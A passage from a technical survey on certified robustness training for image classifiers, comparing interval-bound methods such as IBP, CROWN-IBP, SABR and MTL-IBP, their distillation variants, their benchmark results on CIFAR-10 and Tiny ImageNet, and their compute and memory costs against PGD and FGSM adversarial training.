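In practice, the loosest bounds have worked best for training, even though tighter ones are closer to the true worst-case loss. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, attributes this to the loosest bounds' smoothness and continuity. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, cite work by Jovanović and colleagues, which similarly concluded that tighter relaxations make the loss discontinuous and harder to minimise. For instance, the slope of CROWN's lower line for an unstable unit jumps from 0 to 1 when u exceeds |l|, so a tiny change to the weights can shift the whole bound, whereas interval limits change continuously.

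The looseness of IBP also depends on the weights, and training can reduce it. If both units in the example are on, the lead's gradient is (3, 4) − (−4, 3) = (7, 1), so an l∞ change of size ε can lower the lead by at most 8ε. Interval arithmetic adds up the absolute values along every path from pixel to output, which gives a bound of 14ε. The excess comes from the second pixel, whose two paths nearly cancel. If the second unit's weights were (−4, −3), the gradient would be (7, 7) and the interval bound of 14ε would be exact, because no paths would cancel.

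The IBP loss is the same for a slope of 14 whether the classifier can use it or it mostly cancels out. This should push training towards weights whose paths agree in sign, and for such weights the intervals are tight. Melis and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Mao and colleagues, which found that IBP training tightened the propagated bounds in practice, while training on other bounds did not. But networks without such cancellation can represent fewer functions, which probably explains part of IBP's loss of clean accuracy.

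### Stopping the intervals from exploding

Early in training the weights are random, many paths cancel, and the intervals are far too wide. Suppose a layer has n inputs of equal half-width and its weights are Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The linear step multiplies the half-width by nσ√(2/π) on average. The ReLU then halves it on average, if the intervals lie symmetrically around zero. Each layer therefore multiplies the width by

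$$\frac{n\sigma}{\sqrt{2\pi}}$$

With the usual initialisation for ReLU networks, σ = √(2/n), each layer widens the intervals by a factor of √(n/π). For n = 512 this factor is about 13, so six such layers widen the intervals by a factor of about four million. Keeping the width constant requires σ = √(2π)/n, which for n = 512 is about 0.005 instead of the usual 0.06.

Shi and colleagues introduced a low-variance initialisation of this kind in 2021. They also placed batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's inputs using the averages of the current batch, before every ReLU. During the ramp-up they added two regularisers. One penalises growth in the intervals from layer to layer, and the other balances the numbers of units that are on and off. These changes shortened the ramp-up and improved the results, and most later methods have adopted them. De Palma's CIFAR-10 networks, for example,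 train on clean images for one epoch, followed by an 80-epoch ramp-up.

### CROWN-IBP

Zhang and colleagues' CROWN-IBP uses intervals for the hidden units and a linear bound for the output. It takes the limits l and u from IBP, bounds each unstable ReLU between the two lines, and makes a single backward pass from the lead to the pixels. This avoids the repeated backward passes that a full linear bound needs to compute its hidden limits. In the example, the interval limits on the only hidden layer are exact, so CROWN-IBP gives the same bound as the full linear method, −0.13. In a deeper network, its bound is usually looser.

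Training uses a weighted average, β times the CROWN-IBP bound plus 1 − β times the IBP bound, with β falling from 1 to 0 during the ramp-up. Training therefore relies on the linear CROWN-IBP bound at first, when the intervals are widest, and on IBP later. On CIFAR-10, Kaulen and colleagues found that the best final value of β is close to zero at a radius of 8/255 but higher at 2/255. This fits the way linear relaxations loosen as the radius grows.

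### SABR, TAPS and MTL-IBP

A PGD attack underestimates the worst-case loss, while IBP overestimates it. In the example, the cross-entropy at the worst point in the ball is 0.64, and the IBP bound is 0.85. Networks trained only on attacked points are too hard for verifiers to handle, but training only on interval bounds restricts the network more than robustness requires. Later methods use losses between the attack loss and the IBP bound. These losses can fall below the true worst case, so they don't certify robustness during training, and a complete verifier has to provide the certificates afterwards.

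Müller and colleagues' SABR (2023) applies interval arithmetic to a small box inside the ball:

1. Run a PGD attack over the whole ball.
2. Choose a smaller box of radius τε, with τ between 0 and 1. Centre it on the attacked point, then shift it just enough to fit inside the ball.
3. Propagate the small box with IBP and compute cross-entropy from the resulting bounds.

Suppose τ = 0.5 in the example. The attack finds the worst point, (0.8, −0.2), and the small box has radius 0.1 and centre (0.9, −0.1). Within it, h₁ stays between 0.6 and 2.0, and h₂ between −1.6 and −0.2. The second unit is now always off, so the bound on the lead is 0.1, which is the true minimum over the whole ball. If the attack had stopped at (0.8, 0.2), the small box would have given a bound of 0.5, which is too high.

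TAPS, which Mao and colleagues introduced in 2023, divides the network instead of the ball. IBP propagates the ball through the first few layers to get a box of hidden values, and PGD then searches this box for the values that give the worst output from the remaining layers. IBP's box is too large, but PGD may miss its worst point, so the two errors partly offset each other. This helps only if there are ReLUs after the split. If only the last linear layer remained, as in the example, PGD would find the corner that gives the IBP bound of −0.3. STAPS combines TAPS with SABR by starting from SABR's small box.

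MTL-IBP (2024) is simpler. It adds the two losses with a weight α:

$$\alpha\,L_{\text{IBP}}+(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{adv}}$$

$L_{\text{adv}}$ is the loss at the attacked point. A sister method, CC-IBP, takes the weighted average of the leads and then computes the loss once. De Palma calls a loss of this kind expressive if it equals the adversarial loss at α = 0, equals the IBP loss at α = 1, and rises continuously in between. SABR also qualifies, with τ in the role of α. For the example, the losses are:

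| α or τ | SABR | CC-IBP | MTL-IBP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

The best weight depends strongly on the radius. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, De Palma used α = 0.01 for CC-IBP, α = 0.004 for MTL-IBP and τ = 0.01 for SABR. At 8/255, the values were 0.5, 0.5 and 0.7. Even a weight of 0.01 can matter a good deal, because interval bounds can be extremely loose. If the true class leads by 1 at the attacked point and the IBP bound on that lead is −100, CC-IBP with α = 0.01 computes its loss from a lead of −0.01.

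Lowering the weight moves a network towards adversarial training, which can raise certified accuracy before reducing it. Melis and colleagues trained networks on Tiny ImageNet (200 classes of small photographs) with a mixed loss of their own, using eight values of the weight between 0.05 and 0.0005. As the weight fell, clean accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack rose. Certified accuracy also rose at first, because the network was becoming more robust and the verifier could still prove it. Below a certain weight, the proofs began to fail and certified accuracy dropped sharply.

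### Comparing whole trade-offs

One setting trades clean accuracy for certified accuracy, so a method can't be judged well by a single pair of figures. The original SABR network for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 had 79.2% clean and 62.8% certified accuracy. CTBench, a library and benchmark that Mao, Balauca and Vechev published in 2025, reimplemented the main methods and tuned each by grid search, with up to 250 trials. Its SABR network had lower clean accuracy, at 77.9%, but higher certified accuracy, at 63.6%.

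Kaulen and colleagues therefore compared Pareto fronts. A network is on a method's Pareto front if no other network trained with that method does better on one measure without doing worse on the other. For each method and benchmark, they trained 300 networks by searching over training settings from three random starts, with 100 networks from each. The search varied all the important settings together, including the learning rate, ramp-up, training radius, attack strength, and α or τ. After each trial, they used a statistical model of the results so far to choose the settings most likely to extend the front. They scored the trials with fast incomplete verifiers, then checked a selection of the best networks with a complete verifier for up to 1,000 seconds per image.

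The table compares CTBench's figures for CIFAR-10 with those for networks that Kaulen and colleagues selected from their fronts. All the networks had the same seven-layer convolutional architecture, CNN7. Accuracies are in per cent.

| Radius | Method | CTBench clean | CTBench certified | Retuned clean | Retuned certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | IBP | 67.49 | 55.99 | 69.18 | 55.99 |
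| | CROWN-IBP | 67.60 | 57.11 | 76.33 | 60.94 |
| | SABR | 77.86 | 63.61 | 80.15 | 64.44 |
| | MTL-IBP | 78.82 | 64.41 | 79.87 | 64.54 |
| 8/255 | IBP | 48.51 | 35.28 | 50.98 | 35.35 |
| | CROWN-IBP | 48.25 | 32.59 | 52.47 | 34.41 |
| | SABR | 52.71 | 35.34 | 56.06 | 34.26 |
| | MTL-IBP | 54.28 | 35.41 | 54.18 | 35.27 |

CROWN-IBP gained the most from better tuning. At a radius of 2/255, it had trailed MTL-IBP by 11.2 points in clean accuracy and 7.3 in certified accuracy, and tuning cut both gaps to about 3.6 points. Plain IBP still trailed MTL-IBP by 8.5 points in certified accuracy, so mixing in attacks does help at this radius.

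At radius 8/255, that advantage nearly disappears. In CTBench, MTL-IBP had 5.8 points more clean accuracy than IBP at almost the same certified accuracy, but another retuned IBP network reached 52.59% clean and 35.09% certified accuracy, 1.6 and 0.2 points below MTL-IBP. The combined front includes networks from all four methods. On MNIST at radius 0.3, a retuned IBP network had 94.00% certified accuracy, the highest in the comparison.

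Recent methods had also been under-tuned. On Tiny ImageNet at radius 1/255, retuning raised SABR's clean accuracy from 30.6% to 42.1% and its certified accuracy from 21.0% to 27.4%. MTL-IBP's clean accuracy rose from 36.0% to 39.8%, and its certified accuracy from 27.7% to 30.7%. The gains from mixing attack and proof were therefore smaller than claimed at the large radius but larger than previously measured at the small ones.

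For IBP and CROWN-IBP, much of the improvement came from giving the clean loss more weight for longer. Later work had dropped the gradual transition from clean to certified loss as unnecessary. For the mixed losses, α or τ mattered greatly, as did the radii used in training and in the attack. When Kaulen and colleagues varied only α in the published MTL-IBP settings, the resulting front was about as good at 8/255 and somewhat worse at 2/255.

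These figures are optimistic because Kaulen and colleagues chose the settings on the test images, as most papers in this area do. When they repeated the CIFAR-10 search with a separate validation set, every front at 2/255 was worse throughout, and nearly all the fronts at 8/255 were worse too. The fast verifiers' scores also predicted final certified accuracy poorly for MTL-IBP at 2/255, with a rank correlation of only 0.33 over ten networks, so the search may have missed better settings for this method.

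### Learning from an adversarially trained teacher

Adversarially trained networks are more accurate than certified ones, but verifiers can prove almost nothing about them. Two papers from 2026 describe attempts to transfer some of this accuracy to certified networks by distillation, in which a student network learns to imitate a trained teacher. In both, the teacher is an adversarially trained network with the same architecture as the student.

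De Palma's method, CC-Dist, trains the student to match the teacher's features, the activations just before the last layer. It computes the student's features at an attacked point and the interval bounds on those features over the ball. A weighted average of the two, with the same α as in CC-IBP, gives a smaller interval for each feature. The penalty is the squared distance from the teacher's feature on the clean image to the farther end of this interval, summed over features. Training adds this penalty to the CC-IBP loss.

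The table gives average accuracies in per cent over six runs. The last dataset is ImageNet reduced to 64 × 64 pixels.

| Dataset and radius | Training | Clean | AutoAttack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CC-IBP | 79.83 | 69.03 | 63.51 |
| | CC-Dist | 81.59 | 70.62 | 64.43 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CC-IBP | 54.13 | 36.06 | 34.89 |
| | CC-Dist | 55.18 | 36.40 | 35.05 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | CC-IBP | 41.31 | 30.00 | 26.45 |
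| | CC-Dist | 43.86 | 32.30 | 27.61 |
| ImageNet 64 × 64, 1/255 | CC-IBP | 26.41 | 16.75 | 13.56 |
| | CC-Dist | 28.62 | 18.35 | 14.12 |

The 95% confidence intervals for certified accuracy don't overlap at the small radii, so distillation helped there. At 8/255, only clean accuracy improved significantly. Distillation also helped SABR and MTL-IBP at the small radii, although SABR's gains in certified accuracy could be due to chance. At 8/255, neither method improved significantly on any measure.

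Careful tuning can achieve about as much as distillation. Among the SABR networks that Kaulen and colleagues list for CIFAR-10 at 2/255, all trained without a teacher, the highest clean accuracy is 81.96%, with 64.11% certified accuracy. CC-Dist averaged 81.59% and 64.43% over six runs. The SABR network is a single run picked from hundreds by its results on the test images, so its figures are probably more inflated than CC-Dist's averages. But the comparison suggests that better settings can provide part of the gain from distillation.

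Melis and colleagues' method, AD-CERT, imitates the teacher's class probabilities instead:

$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(P_{\text{teacher}}(x)\,\|\,P_{\text{student}}(x_{\text{adv}})\big)+\alpha\,L_{\text{IBP}}$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) measures how far the student's probabilities on the attacked image are from the teacher's on the clean one. This term replaces the adversarial loss in MTL-IBP, and the interval term is unchanged. An ordinary adversarial loss keeps falling as the true class's lead grows, but with a teacher the ideal lead is finite. If the teacher gives the true class a probability of 80% and a rival 10%, the student's ideal lead on the attacked image is ln 8, or about 2.1. A finite target may make verification easier, since larger leads tend to need larger weights, which widen the intervals.

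The student has to train on attacked images for this to work. Melis and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 student without the interval term to match a robust teacher on clean images only. Its AutoAttack accuracy at 2/255 was 30.7%, compared with the teacher's 72.4%. A student trained to match the teacher on attacked images reached 73.6%.

AD-CERT reached 65.08% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, with 79.21% clean accuracy. It certified slightly more images than CC-Dist but classified fewer clean images correctly. Melis and colleagues claim a much larger advantage, 5.4 points, after training both methods with the same code, teacher and settings. In that comparison CC-Dist certified 59.80%, far below De Palma's average of 64.43%. The shared settings were those chosen for AD-CERT, and Melis and colleagues name the teacher as the main remaining difference from De Palma's set-up. Most of the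 5.4-point gap therefore probably arose because the teacher was unsuitable for CC-Dist.

### How much the random seed matters

Many of these differences are below one point, so it matters how much certified accuracy varies between training runs. It varied most among the ten ordinarily trained MNIST networks of Le and Cao, mentioned earlier. At radius 0.007, their certified accuracy on 100 test images averaged 54.3%, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points and a gap of 83 points between the best and worst networks. The standard deviation was 22.3 points at radius 0.006 and 20.5 points at radius 0.008. On a dataset of Mars photographs, where the task is to detect frost, the standard deviation ranged from 4.9 to 11.8 points.

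Le and Cao also tested whether seeds that gave a high certified share on some images did so on others. They split the 100 images into halves and correlated the networks' certified shares on the two. The correlation was at least 0.97 on MNIST, so some networks were easier to certify than others. For the frost images it ranged from 0.31 to 0.83, depending on the radius. These correlations are rough, since they come from ten networks and 50 images per half, and we should expect lower ones where the networks differ less.

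Le and Cao also list the CROWN-IBP and SABR papers among those without confidence intervals. But networks trained for certification vary far less. When Kaulen and colleagues retrained each selected configuration with three seeds, the standard deviation never exceeded 0.5 points. De Palma's 95% intervals for CC-Dist on CIFAR-10 are ±0.24 points at 2/255 and ±0.50 at 8/255.

By this measure, the gap of several points between IBP and the mixed losses at 2/255 is well beyond chance, but AD-CERT's lead over CC-Dist is not. That lead is 0.5 points at 2/255 and 0.3 at 8/255, and AD-CERT's certified accuracy at 8/255 differed by 0.24 points between two reported results. Picking the best of many runs makes such small leads even less reliable. Kaulen and colleagues found that some configurations on their fronts were no longer optimal when they averaged over three seeds.

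### The price in clean accuracy

De Palma's teachers and students have the same architecture, so comparing them shows what certified training gives up relative to adversarial training. The figures are for single CIFAR-10 networks, in per cent, with certified accuracy measured on the first 500 test images:

| Radius | Training | Clean | AutoAttack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Adversarial (teacher) | 88.23 | 73.26 | 1.2 |
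| | CC-Dist (student) | 81.55 | 70.71 | 64.4 |
| 8/255 | Adversarial (teacher) | 78.16 | 41.62 | 0.0 |
| | CC-Dist (student) | 55.13 | 36.80 | 35.8 |

Certified training lowers clean accuracy by 6.7 points at 2/255 and 23.0 points at 8/255. The retuned IBP network at 2/255 reached 69.18% clean accuracy, 19 points below the teacher, so mixed losses and distillation have recovered well over half of the original drop. At 8/255, the two retuned IBP networks were 26 to 27 points below the teacher, so these methods have recovered very little.

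The student is also less robust to attack than the teacher, by 2.6 points at 2/255 and 4.8 at 8/255. At 8/255, the student's certified accuracy is only about a point below its AutoAttack accuracy, so a better verifier could raise it by about a point at most. Any larger gain has to come from training a more robust network.

De Palma suspects that ReLU networks have a fundamental limit at 8/255. SortNet, a network built to be 1-Lipschitz for l∞ changes, has the best certified accuracy at that radius, 40.39%, with a clean accuracy of 54.84%. But at 2/255 it certifies only 56.94%, well behind the mixed losses.

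The table lists the highest certified accuracies that appear in the 2026 papers by Kaulen and colleagues, De Palma, and Melis and colleagues, including the earlier results they cite. All radii are l∞.

| Dataset | Radius | Training | Clean (%) | Certified (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | AD-CERT | 99.25 | 98.53 |
| MNIST | 0.3 | IBP, retuned | 98.52 | 94.00 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | AD-CERT | 79.21 | 65.08 |
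| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | SortNet | 54.84 | 40.39 |
| CIFAR-10, ReLU networks | 8/255 | AD-CERT | 53.69 | 35.84 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 1/255 | MTL-IBP, retuned | 39.75 | 30.67 |
| ImageNet 64 × 64 | 1/255 | CC-Dist, average | 28.62 | 14.12 |

A second evaluation of AD-CERT at 2/255 gave 65.20%. In the 2019 experiments at this radius, KW and PER each certified about 52% of CIFAR-10 images, with clean accuracies of 61% and 73% respectively. Those networks were smaller than CNN7, so not all of the progress since then comes from the training loss.

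## Training compute compared with iterative adversarial training

The baseline, adversarial training with an h-step PGD attack, needs h + 1 pairs of forward and backward passes per batch. KW and PER need far more, but plain IBP needs fewer passes per batch than adversarial training with a 5-step attack. Memory, the number of epochs and the number of tuning runs also affect the total, and they can reverse a comparison based on single batches.

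### Multiplications per image

Liu and colleagues compared the methods on a fully connected network with N layers, n units in each hidden layer, m input values and k classes. Multiplying an n × n weight matrix by a vector takes n² multiplications, so a forward pass takes about Nn². Liu and colleagues left the number of attack steps, h, out of PGD's complexity because h is usually much smaller than n or m, but the table includes it. The last column converts the formulas into forward passes for N = 5, n = 1,000 and m = 784 (the size of an MNIST image), counting two passes for each PGD step and two for IBP.

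| Computation | Multiplications per image | Equivalent forward passes |
|---|---|---|
| PGD attack, 7 steps | Nn²h | 14 |
| PGD attack, 40 steps | Nn²h | 80 |
| IBP | Nn² | 2 |
| MMR and I-PER | Nn²m | 784 |
| CROWN-IBP | Nn³ | 1,000 |
| KW and C-PER | N²n³ | 5,000 |

The formulas omit constant factors, so only large differences matter.

MMR's figure comes from the matrix V, which holds the gradient of every unit's input with respect to the pixels. To compute V for a deep layer, the trainer multiplies an n × n weight matrix by the previous layer's n × m matrix. With n = 1,000 and m = 784, that takes 7.84 × 10⁸ multiplications, while an ordinary forward product takes 10⁶. That is about 10 times as many as a 40-step attack needs at the same layer (8 × 10⁷) and 56 times as many as a 7-step attack needs (1.4 × 10⁷). Updating the weights widens the gap, because backpropagating through a matrix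 product requires two more products of the same size, and adversarial training does this update only for the final attacked images, not at every attack step.

KW computes bounds for each hidden layer by working backwards from all n of its units. Each step back through a layer multiplies two n × n matrices, which takes n³ multiplications. Each of the N layers needs up to N such steps, so the total is at most N²n³ multiplications.

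The entry for CROWN-IBP is much too high for a problem with ten classes. The method's single backward pass starts from the k − 1 leads, so each step back multiplies a matrix with nine rows rather than a thousand. This takes about Nn²k multiplications, or roughly ten forward passes. The intervals add two more, which brings the total to slightly less than that of a 7-step attack. With the 200 classes of Tiny ImageNet, the same calculation gives about 200 forward passes.

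Liu and colleagues rank I-PER below CROWN-IBP in complexity because they assume that the input dimension m is smaller than the hidden-layer width n. The corrected count reverses this ranking. The assumption is also doubtful for their own networks, since a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values and the last hidden layer of their convolutional network has 100 units.

When Liu and colleagues describe the extra computation for PER as negligible, they are comparing it with other methods that use linear bounds. They also treat the computation that the PGD attack adds in PER+at as negligible, which implies that computing the bounds takes far longer than running the attack.

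### When the region matrix is cheap

Croce and colleagues state that one forward pass is enough to compute V for every layer, with little overhead beyond computing the network's output. The forward pass shows which units are on, but the trainer still has to multiply the matrices, and how long that takes depends on the network's depth.

In the first hidden layer, V is the weight matrix itself, so it needs no computation, and its row norms are the same for every image. For a network with a single hidden layer, only the gradients of the logits remain to be computed. With 1,024 hidden units and ten classes on MNIST, these take about 8 million multiplications per image, compared with 0.8 million for a forward pass. MMR therefore adds the equivalent of about ten forward passes, which is less than a 7-step attack adds. With more hidden layers, the n²m term appears and the overhead is no longer small.

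Convolutions can reduce the number of multiplications, because each unit depends on only a patch of the image. The convolutional networks in these experiments used 4 × 4 kernels that move two pixels at a time, so on MNIST a unit in the first layer depends on at most 16 pixels and a unit in the second on at most 100. Standard routines for convolutions and matrix products don't skip the zeros in V, but software that did would need about 16 times the multiplications of a forward product in the second layer and 100 times in the third, instead of 784 times.

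The gap in running time may also be smaller than the gap in the number of multiplications. The steps of a PGD attack have to run one after another, whereas a graphics card can compute all the columns of V at once. Small networks leave much of the card idle, so on them MMR may take less than ten times as long as a 40-step attack.

The version for several norms adds little compute because Croce and Hein use the same matrices for the l1 and l∞ penalties and compute only a second norm for each row. This takes about nm operations per layer, a thousandth of the n²m needed to build the matrix when n = 1,000.

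### Margin searches and Lipschitz bounds

Methods that search for the decision boundary without proving anything are easier to compare with adversarial training, because they use the same forward and backward passes. MMA runs a PGD attack and then ten steps of bisection. Bisection needs no gradients, so the ten steps take ten forward passes, equivalent to about five forward-backward pairs. With a 10-step attack, MMA would need about 16 pairs per batch, compared with 11 for adversarial training with the same attack. DyART takes 20 FAB steps of one pair each, so it needs about twice as many pairs as 10-step adversarial training.

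The first-order estimate in the large-margin loss needs only one extra backward pass if the loss includes just the strongest rival class, and nine if it includes every rival in a ten-class problem. It needs the least compute of these methods, but it failed under AutoAttack. LLR searches for the least linear direction using gradient steps that each take as long as a PGD step, so it saves time only if it uses fewer steps.

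Training with a Lipschitz bound needs no attack, and the extra computation depends on the weight matrices, not the number of images. The trainer can repeatedly multiply one vector by a matrix and its transpose to approximate the matrix's largest singular value. This takes about as much computation as adding a few inputs to the batch.

Keeping a matrix orthogonal takes longer. Multiplying two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices takes 10⁹ multiplications, as many as applying one of them to 1,000 vectors. If a network applies the matrix at 16 × 16 image positions for a batch of 256 images, it processes 65,536 vectors, so an extra matrix product adds only 1.5% to that work. An orthogonal convolution generally needs a separate matrix for each spatial frequency. A 16 × 16 grid has 256 frequencies, which makes the overhead several times the forward pass. This fits Hu and colleagues' view that orthogonality had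 kept earlier networks small. LipNeXt avoids such convolutions, but with up to two billion parameters it still needs far more computation than the small networks in most of the other experiments.

### Memory

PGD's memory use doesn't grow with the number of steps, because each step can overwrite the results of the one before. IBP stores two limits per hidden unit instead of one value. MMR stores a row of V for each unit. In the MNIST network with 4,804 ReLUs, that is 3.8 million numbers per image, or 15 MB at four bytes each, compared with 19 kB for the units' ordinary outputs. A batch of 100 images needs 1.5 GB. The same architecture on CIFAR-10 has about 1.3 times as many units and 3.9 times as many input values, so a batch of 100 needs about 7.7 GB, excluding gradients.

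Linear bounds also need large matrices. Liu and colleagues report that their parallel lines save up to three quarters of the memory for the slopes, but they still had to subsample each batch to fit their convolutional networks on a 12 GB card.

### Computing fewer bounds

On CIFAR-10, they bounded only ten images in each batch of 100, which takes about a tenth of the time and memory of bounding all 100. Over 100 epochs, each image contributes to the penalty about ten times instead of 100. The average penalty over ten random images is an unbiased estimate of the batch average, but its sampling error is about √10, or 3.2, times as large as for 100 images.

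Liu and colleagues took 218 seconds to compute one round of CROWN's linear bounds for the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images on their convolutional network. At that speed, bounding the 50,000 training images would take about 18 minutes per epoch, or 30 hours over 100 epochs, even without backpropagation through the bounds. Bounding one image in ten would reduce this to roughly three hours, which fits their report that every experiment finished within several hours on a single Titan Xp card.

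Subsampling works better with a penalty added to the clean loss than with a loss that replaces it. In PER+at, the 90 images in a batch without bounds still contribute clean and adversarial losses. By the end of IBP training, only the interval loss remains, so images without bounds contribute nothing. This probably explains why subsampling hurt the interval baselines so badly on CIFAR-10. It also saved them very little computation. By the formulas above, I-PER on a tenth of a CIFAR-10 batch takes as many multiplications as about 307 forward passes per image in the batch, while IBP on every image takes about two. The interval baselines could therefore have used the full batch and still needed far less computation than PER.

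Random projections keep all the images but replace exact norms with estimates. Wong, Kolter and two co-authors introduced them for KW in 2018. To bound a unit against an l∞ attacker, KW needs the l1 norm of the unit's coefficients on the pixels. Computing the coefficients for all n units is the slow part. Instead, the trainer can:

1. Draw r random vectors, each with independent entries from a standard Cauchy distribution.
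2. Pass them through the linearised network, which gives the product of every unit's coefficient vector with each random vector.
3. For each unit, take the median absolute value of its r products.

The method works because a weighted sum of independent Cauchy variables is also Cauchy, and its scale is the sum of the absolute weights. This scale is both the required l1 norm and the median absolute value of the distribution. Estimating the bound's other terms the same way replaces one factor of n in KW's complexity with r. For n = 1,000 and r = 50, this divides the number of multiplications by 20.

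The estimated bounds are no longer valid, because about half the estimates are too small. The standard error of the median is about π/(2√r) of the true norm, or 22% for r = 50. Training can tolerate this noise, but certification still requires computing exact bounds afterwards. The same estimate could replace MMR's row norms for l∞. With r = 50, a deep layer would take 5 × 10⁷ multiplications, fewer than for a 40-step attack, but training would then push away hyperplanes whose distances are only rough estimates.

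### Single-step attacks and their collapse

Adversarial training doesn't always need many attack steps, so comparing certified training only with many-step attacks can make certified training look less compute-intensive than it is. With the single-step attack FGSM, adversarial training needs two pairs of forward and backward passes per batch. However, it can suffer catastrophic overfitting, in which the network suddenly loses nearly all its robustness to PGD during training but stays robust to FGSM.

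De Palma, Durand and colleagues (2024) reproduced the collapse on CIFAR-10 in *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness*, training PreActResNet18, an 18-layer residual network, for 30 epochs. At a radius of 8/255, robustness to PGD fell to nearly zero about halfway through training, while accuracy against FGSM on the training images jumped. At 24/255, the network had no robustness to PGD by the third epoch. FGSM always lands on a corner of the l∞ box, so the network can learn to classify corners correctly while remaining vulnerable elsewhere in the box. This is a form of the gradient obfuscation that Qin and colleagues observed.

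Adding noise to the attack delays the collapse without adding passes. One variant starts from a random point in the box and takes a step of 1.25ε. A later one, N-FGSM, usually draws its starting point from a box twice as wide, takes a step of ε and doesn't clip the result back into the original box. At 8/255, N-FGSM reached 37.8% accuracy under AutoAttack on a seven-layer convolutional network, compared with 37.3% for 5-step PGD training (PGD-5) and 40.1% for 10-step training (PGD-10). At 16/255, however, its average accuracy over five runs fell to 7.1%, with a 95% confidence interval wider than the average, and at 24/255 it was 0.2%.

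### Interval penalties that prevent the collapse

De Palma and colleagues noticed that networks trained with more attack steps also had tighter interval bounds. At 24/255, the seven-layer network's IBP loss was about 3.3 million after N-FGSM training, 213,000 after PGD-5 and 26,000 after PGD-10. All three are far too high for a certificate. But tight interval bounds limit how much a network's output can change within the ball, and therefore how much it can curve there, so the team tested whether an interval penalty could prevent the collapse.

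MTL-IBP is hard to use on a deep network because the intervals start out so wide. PreActResNet18 starts with an IBP loss of about 2 × 10¹⁶ at radius 24/255. De Palma and colleagues found another combination, Exp-IBP, easier to control:

$$L_{\text{adv}}^{\,1-\alpha}\,L_{\text{IBP}}^{\,\alpha}$$

Suppose the adversarial loss is 2, the IBP loss is 10¹⁶ and α is 0.02. The weighted sum in MTL-IBP is then 2 × 10¹⁴, while Exp-IBP gives about 4.1. A weight of 10⁻¹⁶ would keep the MTL-IBP total small, but once the IBP loss had fallen to a million, the IBP term would add only 10⁻¹⁰. In Exp-IBP, halving the IBP loss multiplies the total by 2^−α whatever its size, so the penalty still works after the intervals have shrunk.

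Interval bounds take about two network evaluations, one with the ordinary weights and one with their absolute values. That matters little beside a 10-step attack but a good deal beside a single step. ForwAbs, a simpler penalty that De Palma and colleagues propose, needs only the second evaluation. It adds λ times the sum of the entries of $\bar\delta^{\,N}$ to the adversarial loss, where

$$\bar\delta^{\,1}=2\varepsilon\,|W^{(1)}|\,\mathbf 1,\qquad \bar\delta^{\,l}=|W^{(l)}|\,\bar\delta^{\,l-1}$$

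and $\mathbf 1$ is a vector of ones. This is the width of the interval bounds if every ReLU passes its whole input interval on. In the two-unit network from the previous section, with an l∞ radius of 0.2, each hidden unit's input has an interval of width 2.8, so ForwAbs gives the lead a width of 5.6. IBP gives 3.2, because the second ReLU cuts its interval from 2.8 to 0.4.

The ForwAbs formula uses only the weights and the radius, not the image, so one evaluation can serve a whole batch. This helps explain why De Palma and colleagues measured very little overhead. ForwAbs also stays the same when training multiplies a unit's incoming weights by some factor and divides its outgoing weights by the same factor, whereas an l1 penalty on the weights can change. In their test, a strong l1 penalty did not reduce the IBP loss to a level comparable with ForwAbs.

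MTL-IBP, Exp-IBP and ForwAbs all prevented the collapse of FGSM training at both 8/255 and 24/255. De Palma and colleagues chose the penalty weights for these FGSM runs on the test images, so the result shows only that suitable weights exist. For N-FGSM, they chose the weights on separate validation images. The table gives AutoAttack accuracy (%) on CIFAR-10 at 24/255 after 30 epochs, with N-FGSM as the attack in Exp-IBP and ForwAbs. CNN-7 is the seven-layer network and CNN-5 is a five-layer version.

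| Network | IBP loss before training | Exp-IBP | ForwAbs | PGD-5 | PGD-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet18 | 2.2 × 10¹⁶ | 13.7 | 12.9 | 12.4 | 15.8 |
| CNN-7 | 8.7 × 10⁵ | 14.5 | 15.0 | 13.3 | 16.0 |
| CNN-5 | 1.1 × 10⁴ | 15.3 | 14.4 | 12.9 | 15.3 |

Both penalties beat PGD-5 on average on every network, though the differences on PreActResNet18 were within the spread between runs. Exp-IBP matched PGD-10 only on the shallowest network, where the intervals start out narrowest.

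De Palma and colleagues timed the methods on one GTX 1080Ti card. PGD-10 took almost twice as long as PGD-5, as expected, since it needs 11 pairs of forward and backward passes and PGD-5 needs 6. Exp-IBP should need about four pairs, two for N-FGSM and two for the bounds, but it took only slightly less time than PGD-5. Interval arithmetic is therefore slower in practice than you would expect from the number of passes.

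On CIFAR-100, the penalties prevented the collapse but didn't match multi-step training. ELLE-A, which penalises departures from local linearity, did better there at every radius. It was much slower than ForwAbs on the GTX 1080Ti, but De Palma and colleagues found that its overhead depends heavily on the card and is smaller on newer ones. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, N-FGSM alone never collapsed, but adding MTL-IBP made it collapse at 12/255.

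A trainer can also let N-FGSM collapse and keep the best network from an earlier epoch. De Palma and colleagues chose that network by running a 50-step PGD attack on 1,000 held-out images after every epoch. Each check takes 50,000 forward-backward passes on single images, about half as many as an epoch of N-FGSM training. On CIFAR-10 at 20/255, keeping the best network raised N-FGSM's average AutoAttack accuracy from 10.3% to 12.8%, still below ForwAbs (14.2%) and Exp-IBP (15.9%). On CIFAR-100 at 24/255, it reached 4.3%, slightly above both ForwAbs and Exp-IBP, although the confidence intervals overlap.

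### Epochs, and the radii where IBP beats PGD

Liu and colleagues trained MMR, KW, PER and their adversarial baseline for 100 epochs each, so the difference in compute came from how much computation each step took. They excluded a method that trains one layer at a time because it needed 200 epochs per layer, or 800 in all for the convolutional network. It didn't converge well with 25 epochs per layer.

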